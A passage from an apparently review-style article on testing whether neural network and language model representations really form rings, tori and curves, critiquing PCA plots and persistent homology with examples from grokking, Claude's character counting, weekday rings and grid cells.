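Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also checked the phases in hundreds of trained networks. The two attention designs had similar distributions, with most phases matching, while the side-by-side design had widely spread phases. The simple formula doesn't fit every neuron. With learned attention, some also contain a term that depends directly on a + b, as the Clock method would require. The attention layer therefore does a little of the Clock computation, but not enough to change the overall shape.

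To follow the shapes through the layers, the team trained models with one, two and three layers, with 100 random starts for each model, and estimated Betti numbers at every layer. In the first layer, the side-by-side networks had a torus and the others mostly had discs. From the second layer onwards, the side-by-side networks had a circle, the shape of the correct answers. The others had either a circle or a disc, and some discs remained even in the logits, the scores the network gives to possible answers.

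Those final discs were errors in the count. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues inspected some of them by hand and found that persistent homology had missed a small hole in each one. The output scores are weaker for some pairs of numbers than for others, so they form a broad ring instead of a thin circle. When the hole is small compared with the ring, its bar is short and easily mistaken for noise. Bobrowski and Skraba's significance test also had difficulty detecting a hole one fifth as wide as the ring around it.

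A count of (1, 0, 0) is therefore weak evidence for a disc in any layer. The evidence for discs in the first layer is stronger because it also includes the phases and the shares of variance. The circles in later layers are better supported than the discs, since small holes make the count too low, not too high.

### A loop that appears during training

Some networks first memorise their training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this grokking. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied it in a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They used PCA to plot the embeddings, the vectors the network learns for its input numbers. The plot showed a disordered cloud after 1,000 training steps and a ring after 100,000.

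Numbers that wrap round at 97 should form a ring, but the projection could have created the one in the picture. The team therefore computed persistent homology on the embeddings throughout training and compared the lifetime of the longest-lived loop with that in clouds of random points. The lifetime of the loop in the embeddings was negligible before grokking, rose sharply when the network began to generalise, and then stayed high.

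This test suited the error they had in mind because neither a set of equidistant points nor an open spring with widely separated ends has a long loop bar, even though both can look like a ring in a projection. The change at grokking is further evidence because it links the loop to the network's ability to solve the task.

The calculation proves that the complex built on the 97 points contains a loop at certain scales. As with the months, a long bar doesn't show that anything lies between the points. It also doesn't identify the plane the loop lies in, so a match with the PCA ring needs separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call the result "mathematical proof" that the loop exists in the high-dimensional space and say that it validates the PCA circle.

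The comparison with random points is also incomplete, because the paper plots only lifetimes. Training can change the overall size of the embeddings, which affects lifetimes but not death-to-birth ratios. Random points with the same covariance matrix as the embeddings would also have been a stricter baseline.

The team also checked the order of the numbers by comparing each embedding's angle around the ring with the number it represents. The correlation approached 1 after grokking. They measured how far the representation of a + b was from the result of combining the representations of a and b, and this error fell to nearly zero. These results make a random or scrambled loop very unlikely. Together with the lifetime curve, they are strong empirical evidence, but not proof, of a ring that follows the arithmetic.

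### Shapes made by joining edges

An experimenter can also build a system with a chosen topology and test whether a network recovers that topology. *CHyLL* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden jumps. For example, a bouncing ball's velocity reverses almost instantly when it hits the ground. Neural networks have difficulty predicting such jumps because they normally compute continuous functions.

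In one system, a point moves across a square at constant velocity. When it reaches the right edge, it jumps to the left edge at the same height, and when it reaches the top, it jumps to the bottom. Joining the opposite edges removes the jumps and turns the square into a torus. In another system, a point that reaches the top returns at the bottom with left and right exchanged. Joining the edges this way gives a Klein bottle, a closed surface without separate inside and outside faces. It needs four dimensions to avoid passing through itself.

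The CHyLL method trains an encoder to map each position in the square to a point in a latent space, whose coordinates are learned. This space had four dimensions in the main experiments. A second network learns smooth motion in it. The training data contain only positions over time, and the method treats unusually large changes between successive positions as jumps. One part of the training objective pulls together the latent points before and after each jump, while other parts discourage the encoder from distorting angles or collapsing all the points into one.

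After training, Teng and colleagues passed a grid of positions through the encoder and computed the bars of the resulting point cloud. They found Betti numbers of (1, 2, 1) for the torus and (1, 1, 0) for the Klein bottle, as theory predicts. The network never received these numbers, but the training objective rewarded joining the edges. The result therefore shows that the training worked, but it does not show that an ordinary network would learn the same shape.

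The Klein bottle's Betti numbers depend on the arithmetic the software uses. They are (1, 1, 0) modulo an odd prime but (1, 2, 1), the same as for a torus, modulo 2. Gardner and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in the grid-cell study by working modulo 47.

The bouncing ball gave (1, 0, 0). Teng and colleagues associate these numbers with a projective plane, another closed surface, but a disc has them too and is the better explanation here. The ball's possible heights and velocities form a half-plane whose edge represents contact with the ground. Each bounce joins a downward velocity on that edge to an upward one. This folds the edge onto itself and makes a cone, which has the same topology as a disc.

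The team also varied the number of latent dimensions and measured the average squared error of long predictions:

| System | Fewest dimensions without self-crossing | Error with 3 | Error with 4 | Error with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein bottle | 4 | 0.102 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Torus | 3 | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 0.845 | 0.271 | 0.195 |

Going from four dimensions to three increased the error more than fourfold for the Klein bottle, 3.1-fold for the bouncing ball and 2.6-fold for the torus. Teng and colleagues explain the Klein bottle's increase by noting that the surface needs four dimensions, so in three some distinct states must share a latent point. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the shapes for the bouncing ball and the torus both fit in three dimensions. Extra dimensions also let the encoder bend a surface with less stretching, which makes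 the motion easier to learn. A rise in error after removing a dimension is therefore not enough to show that the representation has begun to cross itself.

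## Curved representations in language models and how far they have been checked

For most concepts in a language model, neither theory nor the task determines the shape of the representation in advance. A researcher who sees a curve in a PCA plot therefore has to test it with other measurements. Researchers have tested some of the best-known cases more thoroughly than others.

### Character counts

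Emails, source code and scanned documents often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a language model has to estimate how many characters the current line already holds. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, without their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the model's activations along with the character count, which is the number of characters since the last line break.

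A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. After the model's layer 1, such a probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which means it accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count. A probe can do equally well whether the counts lie along a straight line or a curve. For example, height alone gives a point's exact position along a helix.

The team averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. The first three show a twisting curve like a helix, and the next three show a more complex twist that a three-dimensional plot would leave out. The 95 per cent figure applies only to the averages, because averaging removes most of the variation that the rest of the text causes in individual activations.

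Any smoothly ordered data produce waves in PCA, so the interventions are better evidence than the plots. When the team deleted the leading components from the activations at one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a second test, the prompt had reached 42 characters on a line with a limit of 50, and the next word no longer fitted. The team subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count, changing the activations only within the six-dimensional subspace. This was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

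These tests show that the six dimensions carry the count, but they would work for any arrangement of the 150 averages. The model's weights provide evidence for the curve itself. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to use by comparing a vector computed from the current token with vectors computed from earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues found a head that rotates the curve of character counts against a similar curve of line widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between vectors on the two curves from about 0.25 to almost 1. A random head in the same layer produced almost no alignment. The head therefore responds when the line of text is nearly full, whatever its width. This would not be possible if the counts lay on a straight line, because there would be no curve to rotate.

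Counting holes would add little here, since an open curve has none. Gaps in the curve are unlikely, because a second set of probes had a typical error of 5 characters, so activations for neighbouring counts probably overlap. It is less certain whether other models also represent character counts along a curve. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine how well open models predict line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which includes Llama 3.1 8B, reports a result contrary to Anthropic's.

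### Ripples from the model and ripples from the projection

The average vector for each count is similar to the vectors for nearby counts, but its cosine similarity becomes negative for counts somewhat further away and positive again for counts beyond those. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and it appears in a plot as ripples along the curve.

A projection can create the same pattern. Imagine 150 unit vectors arranged in a cycle, each similar to its close neighbours and at right angles to all the others. There is no ringing in the full space. The eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are a constant and pairs of waves, as for any evenly spaced cycle. If only the constant and the two slowest pairs remain, five dimensions in all, and the vectors were similar only to very close neighbours, the cosine similarity of two points an angle θ apart becomes approximately

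(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

This equals 1 at θ = 0, falls to −0.25 at about 104°, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the cycle. The last two values were zero before the projection, so the projection produced all of the ringing.

The ringing in Claude has a different origin. Gurnee and colleagues found it in the average vectors themselves and in the probe vectors. They use the five-dimensional example to explain why a network might develop ripples. A model with only a few dimensions available for 150 counts has the same problem as the projection, and ripples keep nearby counts distinguishable. A simulation that doesn't use PCA supports this explanation. The team placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, let each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest, and obtained a rippled curve.

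Anyone studying another model can separate the two origins by computing the similarities before and after the projection. After centring, which subtracts the overall average, each vector's inner products with the whole set add up to zero, so some must be negative. Only the later return to positive values is a sign of ringing.

In three dimensions, the simulation gives a curve like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues point out that Modell and colleagues' plots of colours, dates and years have this shape. Those plots keep only three principal components, so the projection may have contributed to the resemblance.

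### Rings from a dictionary of directions

Engels and colleagues found their rings of weekdays and months with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century also appeared in order.

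They also scored each group so that the test would not depend on a person judging plots by eye. One score measures whether some rotation of a flat plot makes its two coordinates statistically independent, in which case the plot may combine two unrelated features. The other measures how many points lie close to a single line. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. However, the scores use flat PCA projections, so a fold in the projection would affect them too.

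Their interventions used questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They used the first five principal components to fit a plane in which the weekdays formed a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on that circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the plane holds information about the day that the model uses. As with other tests of a subspace, a different arrangement of the seven days in the same plane could also have passed this test.

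Engels and colleagues also moved activations to positions across the plane and recorded the model's top answer. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which supports a circular code more directly. But the top answer is always one of seven days, so the plane would divide into slices whether or not the underlying code was continuous.

A ring is also weak evidence that a model can answer questions about the concept. GPT-2 has clear rings for both weekdays and months, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly.

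### Distance along the concept

Modell and colleagues tested whether distances along a manifold match distances between the concept's values, such as the number of days between two dates. They suppose that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the squared distance d² between the values:

cosine similarity = g(d²),

where g(0) = 1 and g decreases from there. For activations of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2g(d²). When d is small, this is about −2g′(0)d², so a small step d along the concept moves the activation by √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up many small steps shows that every path along the manifold is longer or shorter than the matching path through the concept by the same factor. The manifold can bend through any number of dimensions without affecting this result.

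The hypothesis can be tested in two ways. The first test plots cosine similarity against squared distance. The second uses a graph of near neighbours to estimate distances along the manifold, then checks whether they are proportional to distances between the values.

In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 lay along the curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But distance along the curve was not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues then tried a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and found a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is 5.8 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Persistent homology could not have distinguished the two scales, since both describe a line segment. The team introduced the logarithmic scale after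 the linear scale had failed on the same data, so it still needs to be tested on another model with a different release date.

Measured distances between calendar dates in the OpenAI embedding model had a correlation of 0.97 with distances around the year. This is evidence that the loop closes, because an open curve would put 31 December far from 1 January. But the test still depends on PCA, because the team found that representations usually had to be projected onto a few components before the distances matched. The discarded components often contained clear structure. As with Isomap, false links in the graph are a problem, and a researcher often has to remove them by hand. This requires judging which points should be neighbours, which is part of what the test is meant to establish.

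*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) replaces PCA with a search that uses labels. The method looks for smooth functions of a concept's value that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can predict, then identifies the directions in activation space that encode them. Modell applied it to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, holding out half for testing. Some of the functions were easier to predict than the date itself, and together they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Moving activations along the resulting curve changed the release years the model gave.

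This search can find directions that matter but hold little variance, which PCA can miss, and the held-back titles guard against overfitting. But the search is limited to smooth functions, so it produces a smooth curve even where the activations have gaps.

### Ring scores instead of inspection

All these searches depend on a person to think of a concept or look at plots. Setlur's essay *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* describes an attempt to automate the search. The method follows that of Engels and colleagues up to the point where they inspected the plots. It then reduces each group's cloud to 20 principal components, computes the loop bars and gives the cloud a ring score, which is high if one loop stands out from the others. One version of the score uses a bar's lifetime relative to the size of the cloud, and another uses the ratio of death to birth.

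Setlur judged each group's score by comparing it with the scores of other groups. A low p-value therefore indicates that a group is more ring-like than most others, but doesn't establish that it contains a real loop. The published p-values are all multiples of 1/201, which is consistent with using 200 scores in each comparison. The smallest possible p-value would then be about 0.005. In one search over 1,000 groups, chance alone would produce about 50 p-values below 0.05, including about five at the smallest possible value.

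Most of the groups that passed did not form a ring for any recognisable concept. One had p-values of 0.005 for lifetime and 0.045 for ratio, but its plots showed several small loops, and many of its tokens were capital letters at the start of a text. In another search, three of the groups with the highest ratio scores had lifetime scores of 0.0000, so their loops were tiny compared with their point clouds. No group contained the weekdays or the months.

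Setlur could not find the weekday circle in the PCA plots either, so persistent homology did not miss a visible ring. Setlur suggests two possible causes, a sample of only a million tokens and an autoencoder trained by someone else. A shortage of weekday tokens seems more likely than a problem with the autoencoder, since Engels and colleagues also used ready-made autoencoders for GPT-2 and trained their own only for Mistral.

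Even with enough tokens, the loops would be harder to detect because of their shape. Engels and colleagues note that their rings are parts of a cone, because the radius grows with the strength of the concept. A complete cone has no hole. If the weakest activations lie at a fifth of the full radius, the loop fills in at that narrow end, and its bar is only about a fifth as long as it would be for a ring at full radius. Scaling the activations to length one first would remove most of this effect.

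### Seven days or a continuous ring

Even a long bar would not show whether the points between Monday and Tuesday represent anything in the model. Two earlier results suggested that they do. When Engels and colleagues put "very early" or "very late" before a weekday, the activation in Mistral moved towards the previous or next day. Wurgaft and colleagues found that moving a late-layer activation along a curve fitted through the seven days shifted the output smoothly from one day to the next.

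Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve. But these distances run from one day to another, so they don't test the parts of the curve between days. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the same work, describes the data as seven clusters with a path that the researchers fitted through them.

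Gupta and colleagues tested the stretches directly by fitting the same kind of curve through the seven average activations, but at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B instead of layer 28, and moving an activation round it in equal steps. Activations in the later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days, and this step-like response became stronger with each layer. At layer 28, the activation is so close to the output that small changes pass almost directly into the probabilities, which explains why Wurgaft and colleagues found a smooth result.

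The team then measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation near the end of the model. Sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day. The low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The contrast depends strongly on the model and on the direction of the change:

| Model | Sensitivity between days, relative to at the days: changes along the ring | The same for changes in all directions |
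|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The results for GPT-2 XL are weak evidence for separate states. The argument also assumes that models are less sensitive around naturally occurring activations. Earlier experiments support this assumption, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands why. The pattern might instead come from the seven weekday words in the output. Removing those words weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it.

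### What might lie between two days

If the ring of weekdays were a continuous clock, late Monday would lie between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and recorded the activation at the word for the day. The first principal component almost entirely reflected the hour, and the ring appeared in the second and third components.

The main direction for the hour was at 88 degrees to the plane of the ring, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. The hour shifted activations around the ring, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart on average, so if the ring represented time continuously, midnight would lie about 26 degrees from the centre of each day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those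 caused by the hour.

An intervention led to the same conclusion. The team used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far along the direction outside the ring that separates late from early changed the prediction by one to two hours.

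Positions between days could instead represent uncertainty about the day. The team tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, activations moved towards the centre of the ring, but most stayed on the spoke of one day or the other. Averaging them would have put a point between the spokes, where there were few activations, and any plot of averages carries this risk. The split between spokes is clearest for days two or three apart, because the spokes of neighbouring days are too close to separate cleanly.

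Finally, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday, used about a third to find the plane of the ring, and plotted the rest. The points were widely scattered. A point's typical distance from its day's centre was 0.65 times the ring's radius, and the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To find the cause, the team replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removed any shift that affected all seven days equally. The points then formed seven clusters with largely empty arcs between them, and the typical distance fell to 0.23 radii, because the preceding text had mostly moved the whole ring without turning it.

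The hour test and the web text are good evidence that the arcs between weekdays have no meaning of their own in Llama 3.1 8B. This finding may not extend to concepts such as colour, which have many possible values between any two names. Weekdays are especially likely to have separate states because they are seven separate words.

### The bar from seven points

As with the 12 months, a bar computed from the seven days alone can't show whether anything lies between them. Place seven points at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1. Days that are k steps apart are 2 sin(180° × k/7) apart in a straight line:

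| Scale | Days that join | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.868 | 1 step apart | the loop appears |
| 1.564 | 2 steps apart | triangles thicken the ring into a band |
| 1.950 | 3 steps apart | triangles cover the centre and the loop disappears |

A continuous ring and seven separate states give the same single bar, from 0.868 to 1.950, with a death-to-birth ratio of 2.25.

Using individual activations instead of averages does not fully solve the problem. In a densely filled ring, the loop appears near scale zero, whereas in seven tight clusters it appears only when the gaps between them close. But a thin chain of points across every gap lets the loop form at a smaller scale, however few points the chain contains.

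The web text would probably contain such chains. If the scatter left after subtracting the averages is roughly normal and equal in all directions of the plane, then about 90 of the 32,799 activations for each day would lie past the halfway point towards each neighbouring day. The loop would appear at a small scale, and its bar would look like that of a continuous ring, although the arcs between the days were almost empty. A histogram of the angles would show the seven clusters, but it would not show whether the model treats a position as a time between two days. Testing that required the interventions.

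### Arithmetic without the ring

The same caution applies to claims about how a model uses the ring. Feucht and colleagues found in May 2026 that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers instead of rotating around a circle, and that it does the same for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock.

One of their patching results rules out the month circle at this step. On a circle of months, sums of 3 and 15 are the same point, because both mean March. But when the team patched activations from month questions into addition prompts, questions with the same answer but different sums always made the model output different numbers. When the model had given a wrong answer to a question such as "twenty months after October", the patched activation still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63 per cent of interventions.

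The team traced the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer's multilayer perceptron. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the others in the perceptron reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

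Each period corresponds to a circle in its own plane, and a plot of any one plane would be misleading. For example, the period-10 circle puts sums of 4, 14 and 24 on the same spot, just as the doubled ring put January on July. The circles with periods 20, 50 and 100 together separate these sums. Smoothness alone would not explain the circles, because it would favour slow waves of any period. The team tried every whole-number period up to 150 and could reliably recover only those six.

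To test whether the model uses the circles, the team first found them with addition prompts. It then took the activations for questions about months, weekdays and hours and moved them to the positions of other sums on the circles. The answers changed as predicted, but the team had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the activation also encode the sum.

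These findings don't conflict with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the ring at the word for the starting day. The model can use that ring to identify the day named in the question even if the addition happens elsewhere. The findings also don't rule out a role for the ring of answers that appears in layers 22 to 25, because Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February after the addition.

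## When the topological check gives the wrong answer

A picture in which distant points overlap can pass the persistent homology check, and a correct picture of a loop can fail it.

### Folds without holes

A fold changes the number of holes only if it closes an existing hole or creates a new one. Consider the curve

(s², 0.1s),

with s spread evenly from −1 to 1. It is a narrow hairpin with its tip at s = 0. Its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.0889 and 0.0033, so the first principal component keeps 96.4 per cent of the variance. Projecting onto that component merges every point s with −s. The two ends of the curve land on the same spot, although they are 0.2 apart in a straight line and 2.02 apart along the curve.

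The Betti numbers are (1, 0, 0) before and after the projection. The loop bars don't show the fold either. As the scale rises, edges join the two arms at the tip first and then further out, so no loop opens between them. A sheet of paper folded in half and seen from above passes the check for the same reason. The Swiss roll is different because its layers surround an empty core. Edges between the layers close a loop around the core, and this loop disappears in the PCA picture. But the loop comes from the rolling, and a reader could mistake it for a hole in the sheet.

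Comparing neighbours does detect the hairpin. With 101 evenly spaced values of s, the point at −0.5 is the nearest neighbour of the point at 0.5 in the picture, but ranks only 11th in the full space. A check that used 15 neighbours, however, would count most of the false neighbours as true ones. Comparing path lengths also works, because distances in the picture correlate at only 0.56 with distances along the curve. A graph that links each point to its five nearest neighbours follows the curve, but using six links the two ends directly and shortens the path between them from 2.02 to 0.2.

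If the concept's true values are known, a researcher can compare path lengths with those instead. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, did this with Gardner and colleagues' grid-cell recordings. They compared path lengths through the cloud of activity with three distances on the floor: the straight line across the box, the distance within one tile of the hexagonal pattern, and the distance within a tile whose opposite edges are joined. The third gave the clearest linear relationship, evidence that the torus preserves distances as well as topology. A researcher could make the same comparison on a picture, where a fold would appear as pairs of points with short paths between them but large true distances.

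### Noise in many dimensions

Persistent homology can also miss a loop that PCA shows correctly. Suppose points lie on a circle of radius 1 in d dimensions, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The noise adds about 2σ²d to the squared distance between any two points. With σ = 0.25 and d = 50, it adds 6.25, so points that were almost touching are now about 2.5 apart, and opposite points are 3.2 apart instead of 2. The loop's bar runs from roughly 2.5 to 3.04 instead of from near 0 to 1.73. Individual distances vary randomly by about 0.25, which is enough to produce accidental bars of similar length. As d increases, the true bar shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while the random variation stays the same.

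Damrich, Berens and Kobak measured this effect in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*. With 1,000 points and σ = 0.25, Euclidean distance no longer gave a clear loop beyond about 30 dimensions. A two-dimensional PCA plot of the 50-dimensional cloud still shows the ring, because each of the two directions that contain the circle has nine times the variance of any other direction. The plot keeps only about 27 per cent of the total variance, so low explained variance would be a poor reason to reject it.

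In *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that, as noisy dimensions are added to a fixed number of points, the loop bars move to ever larger scales but don't grow longer. They propose first applying a version of PCA that gives every kept component equal variance, which stops the bars from moving away. But they also prove that noise dominates the components in this limit, so the bars approach those of noise alone. PCA helps only if there are enough points to find the right directions.

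Damrich and colleagues recommend keeping all the dimensions and changing the distance. Nearest neighbours still carry information about the circle even when all distances are similar, so they link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure distances through the graph. Using the shortest path as the distance helped only a little, probably because one link across the circle can destroy the loop. Two distances that average over many paths worked much better. One is the diffusion distance used in diffusion maps. The other is effective resistance, which measures how long a random walk takes to go from one point to another and back. In a large graph, this time depends mostly on how many links the two points have, so they subtract a correction. The corrected distance combines the diffusion distances for all but the shortest walks.

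In tests with known shapes in 50 dimensions, these spectral distances found the correct holes at higher noise levels than Euclidean distance for circles, linked rings and spheres. They also did well on six sets of single-cell data. Malaria parasites have one cycle inside red blood cells and another between humans and mosquitoes. Both spectral distances found these two loops with scores above 0.9 out of 1, while the standard distance for those data missed them.

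The torus was harder. With 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did worse, although both did best when the torus had more points. The team used the known answer to pick the best settings for each distance, which nobody can do for an unfamiliar representation, but the spectral distances were not very sensitive to the settings. No theorem guarantees that the spectral distances work, and they also fail eventually, though at more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance.

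High dimension is not always harmful. Sansford and colleagues studied a model in which every coordinate is a random function of the concept's value, plus noise. If there are p coordinates and φ(z) is the noise-free position for value z, then

|y_i − y_j|²/p ≈ |φ(z_i) − φ(z_j)|²/p + 2σ².

The approximation is good for all pairs at once if the total variance, divided by the largest variance in any direction, is much larger than the logarithm of the number of points, so there can be far fewer dimensions than points. In an example with 1,000 points, a noisy ring emerged as the number of coordinates rose from 3 to 8 to 20.

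These results are compatible because new dimensions help if they carry information about the concept but do harm if they only add noise, and the two teams added different kinds. In Sansford and colleagues' example, the squared distance between opposite points is up to 4 per coordinate, and noise adds only 0.04. In the 50-dimensional circle, the squared distance is 0.08 per coordinate, and noise adds 0.125.

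Activations have no measurement error, but variation caused by the rest of the text has the same effect. If that variation is independent between prompts, averaging 25 activations for each value divides σ² by 25. The bar for the 50-dimensional circle would then run from about 0.5 to 1.8. But averaging can place points where the model has no activations.

### Preparation that decides the result

Many researchers run PCA before computing the bars. *Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) uses persistent homology to find groups of activations for building a steering vector. By default, the method first projects the activations onto 32 principal components, on the grounds that 4,096 dimensions are too many for the computation.

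That reason is weak. For 500 activations, computing the table of distances takes about 500 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second, and the later steps don't use the coordinates. Malhotra and colleagues used Euclidean distances between activations from models with up to 7 billion parameters and did not describe a PCA step.

If PCA has merged two parts of a manifold, bars computed from the projected data can't separate them. Kolpakov and Rivin note that their limit on the damage from PCA is useful "when the retained coordinates capture the relevant geometry", but a check on a PCA plot should itself establish whether they do.

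Removing noise is a better reason to use PCA first, and PCA did make the torus clearer in the grid-cell recordings. But the result depends heavily on the number of components. Damrich and colleagues found that persistent homology did worse with too many components, because more noise remained, and with fewer than the shape needed. Effective resistance did better than PCA on linked rings and on a ring with a narrow waist, and about as well on a plain circle.

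Researchers should therefore compute the bars with several numbers of components. Take again the closed curve

(10 cos 2t, 10 sin 2t, 5 cos 4t, cos t, sin t),

whose first three components merge every point with the one half a turn away. With dense sampling and arithmetic modulo 2, its main loop bars are:

| Components | Variance kept | Loop bars |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.1% | 0 to beyond 17 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0 to 2, and 0 to beyond 17 |
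| 5 | 100% | 0 to 2, and 2 to beyond 17 |

In the full space, the curve goes round twice before it closes, and its two strands are 2 apart. The first bar represents this double trip. At scale 2, edges join the strands, so a single trip closes into a loop. Someone who computed the bars from only three components would see one loop and miss the second strand.

A loop may have a long bar with six components and a short one in the full space. Noise in the other components may have hidden a real loop, or the projection may have closed a gap. A researcher can tell which by checking how distances change as components are added. Pure noise raises all squared distances by about the same amount, which is 6 for the noisy circle between two components and 50. If the projection has closed an open spring, the squared distance between its two ends rises much more than the others. Any random baseline should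 go through the same PCA step as the data.

Changing the distance metric can also create a loop. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, analysed nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from *Kuehneotherium*, an early mammal. The first two principal components explained 93.7 per cent of the variance, and the PCA plot seemed to show a cluster. Persistent homology found one dominant loop with cosine distance but several moderate ones with Euclidean distance. t-SNE also showed a ring only with cosine distance. Marchetti concludes that the teeth form a ring that PCA had obscured.

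The cosine distance could explain this ring, because it treats all points as one unit from the centre. Almost all the variance lies in a plane, so the cosine distance places most teeth near a circle, whether or not the data have a hole in the middle. A filled oval with the same variances would also give a dominant loop. Marchetti's supporting evidence, a U-shaped distribution of cosine distances, has the same weakness, because a filled disc and its rim have the same distribution of cosine distances. A fairer test would compare the teeth with random Gaussian clouds that have the same covariance matrix, using cosine distance for both.

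### Different shapes with the same Betti numbers

Even accurate bars may not identify the shape. A torus and a sphere with two loops attached have the same Betti numbers. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) tells them apart with the cup product, which tests whether two loops together span a surface.

The method starts from the same edge numbers as circular coordinates. Call these numbers α for one loop and β for the other. For a triangle whose corners are a, b and c, in a fixed order, the cup product is

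α(ab) · β(bc).

On a torus, these products add up to a non-zero total over the whole surface, and no other choice of edge numbers makes that total zero. On the sphere with two loops, all the triangles are on the sphere. The sphere has no loops of its own, so α and β can both be set to zero there, which makes their product zero.

Ivshina and colleagues sampled both shapes and found two long loop bars and one long void bar for each, but only the torus had a non-zero product. The test also worked on a torus with a sphere attached, where the longest void bar belonged to the sphere and the product identified the second longest. The test is less reliable with noisy data. On a torus with a tube of radius 2 and noise of 0.3 per coordinate, it never succeeded with 150 landmarks but succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with 250.

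The test confirmed a torus in 17 of 27 grid-cell recordings from Gardner and colleagues, each covering one module in one condition. In two others, the diagram had the expected long bars, but the void appeared only after the longest loop had died, so no single scale had all the features of a torus. Counting long bars would not reveal this. The remaining eight had noisier diagrams. These failures are only weak evidence against a torus, since the analysis used 500 landmarks from each recording. The successes are stronger evidence, but they depend on the six principal components that Gardner and colleagues had used.

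### The choice of arithmetic

The cup-product test can't rule out a Klein bottle, which also has two independent loops with a non-zero product when the calculation is done modulo 2, as it was here. Ivshina and colleagues' theorem assumes an orientable surface, which excludes this case. Gardner and colleagues' bars, computed modulo 47, rule out a Klein bottle for the recordings that had two long bars for loops.

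The Klein bottle's Betti numbers depend on the arithmetic used because it contains a loop that is not the edge of any part of the surface, although two trips round it are. Topologists call this torsion. Modulo 2, two trips count as zero, so the loop remains independent and the whole surface counts as closed, which produces a void. Arithmetic modulo 3 allows division by 2, so a single trip also counts as an edge, and both the loop and the void disappear from the count.

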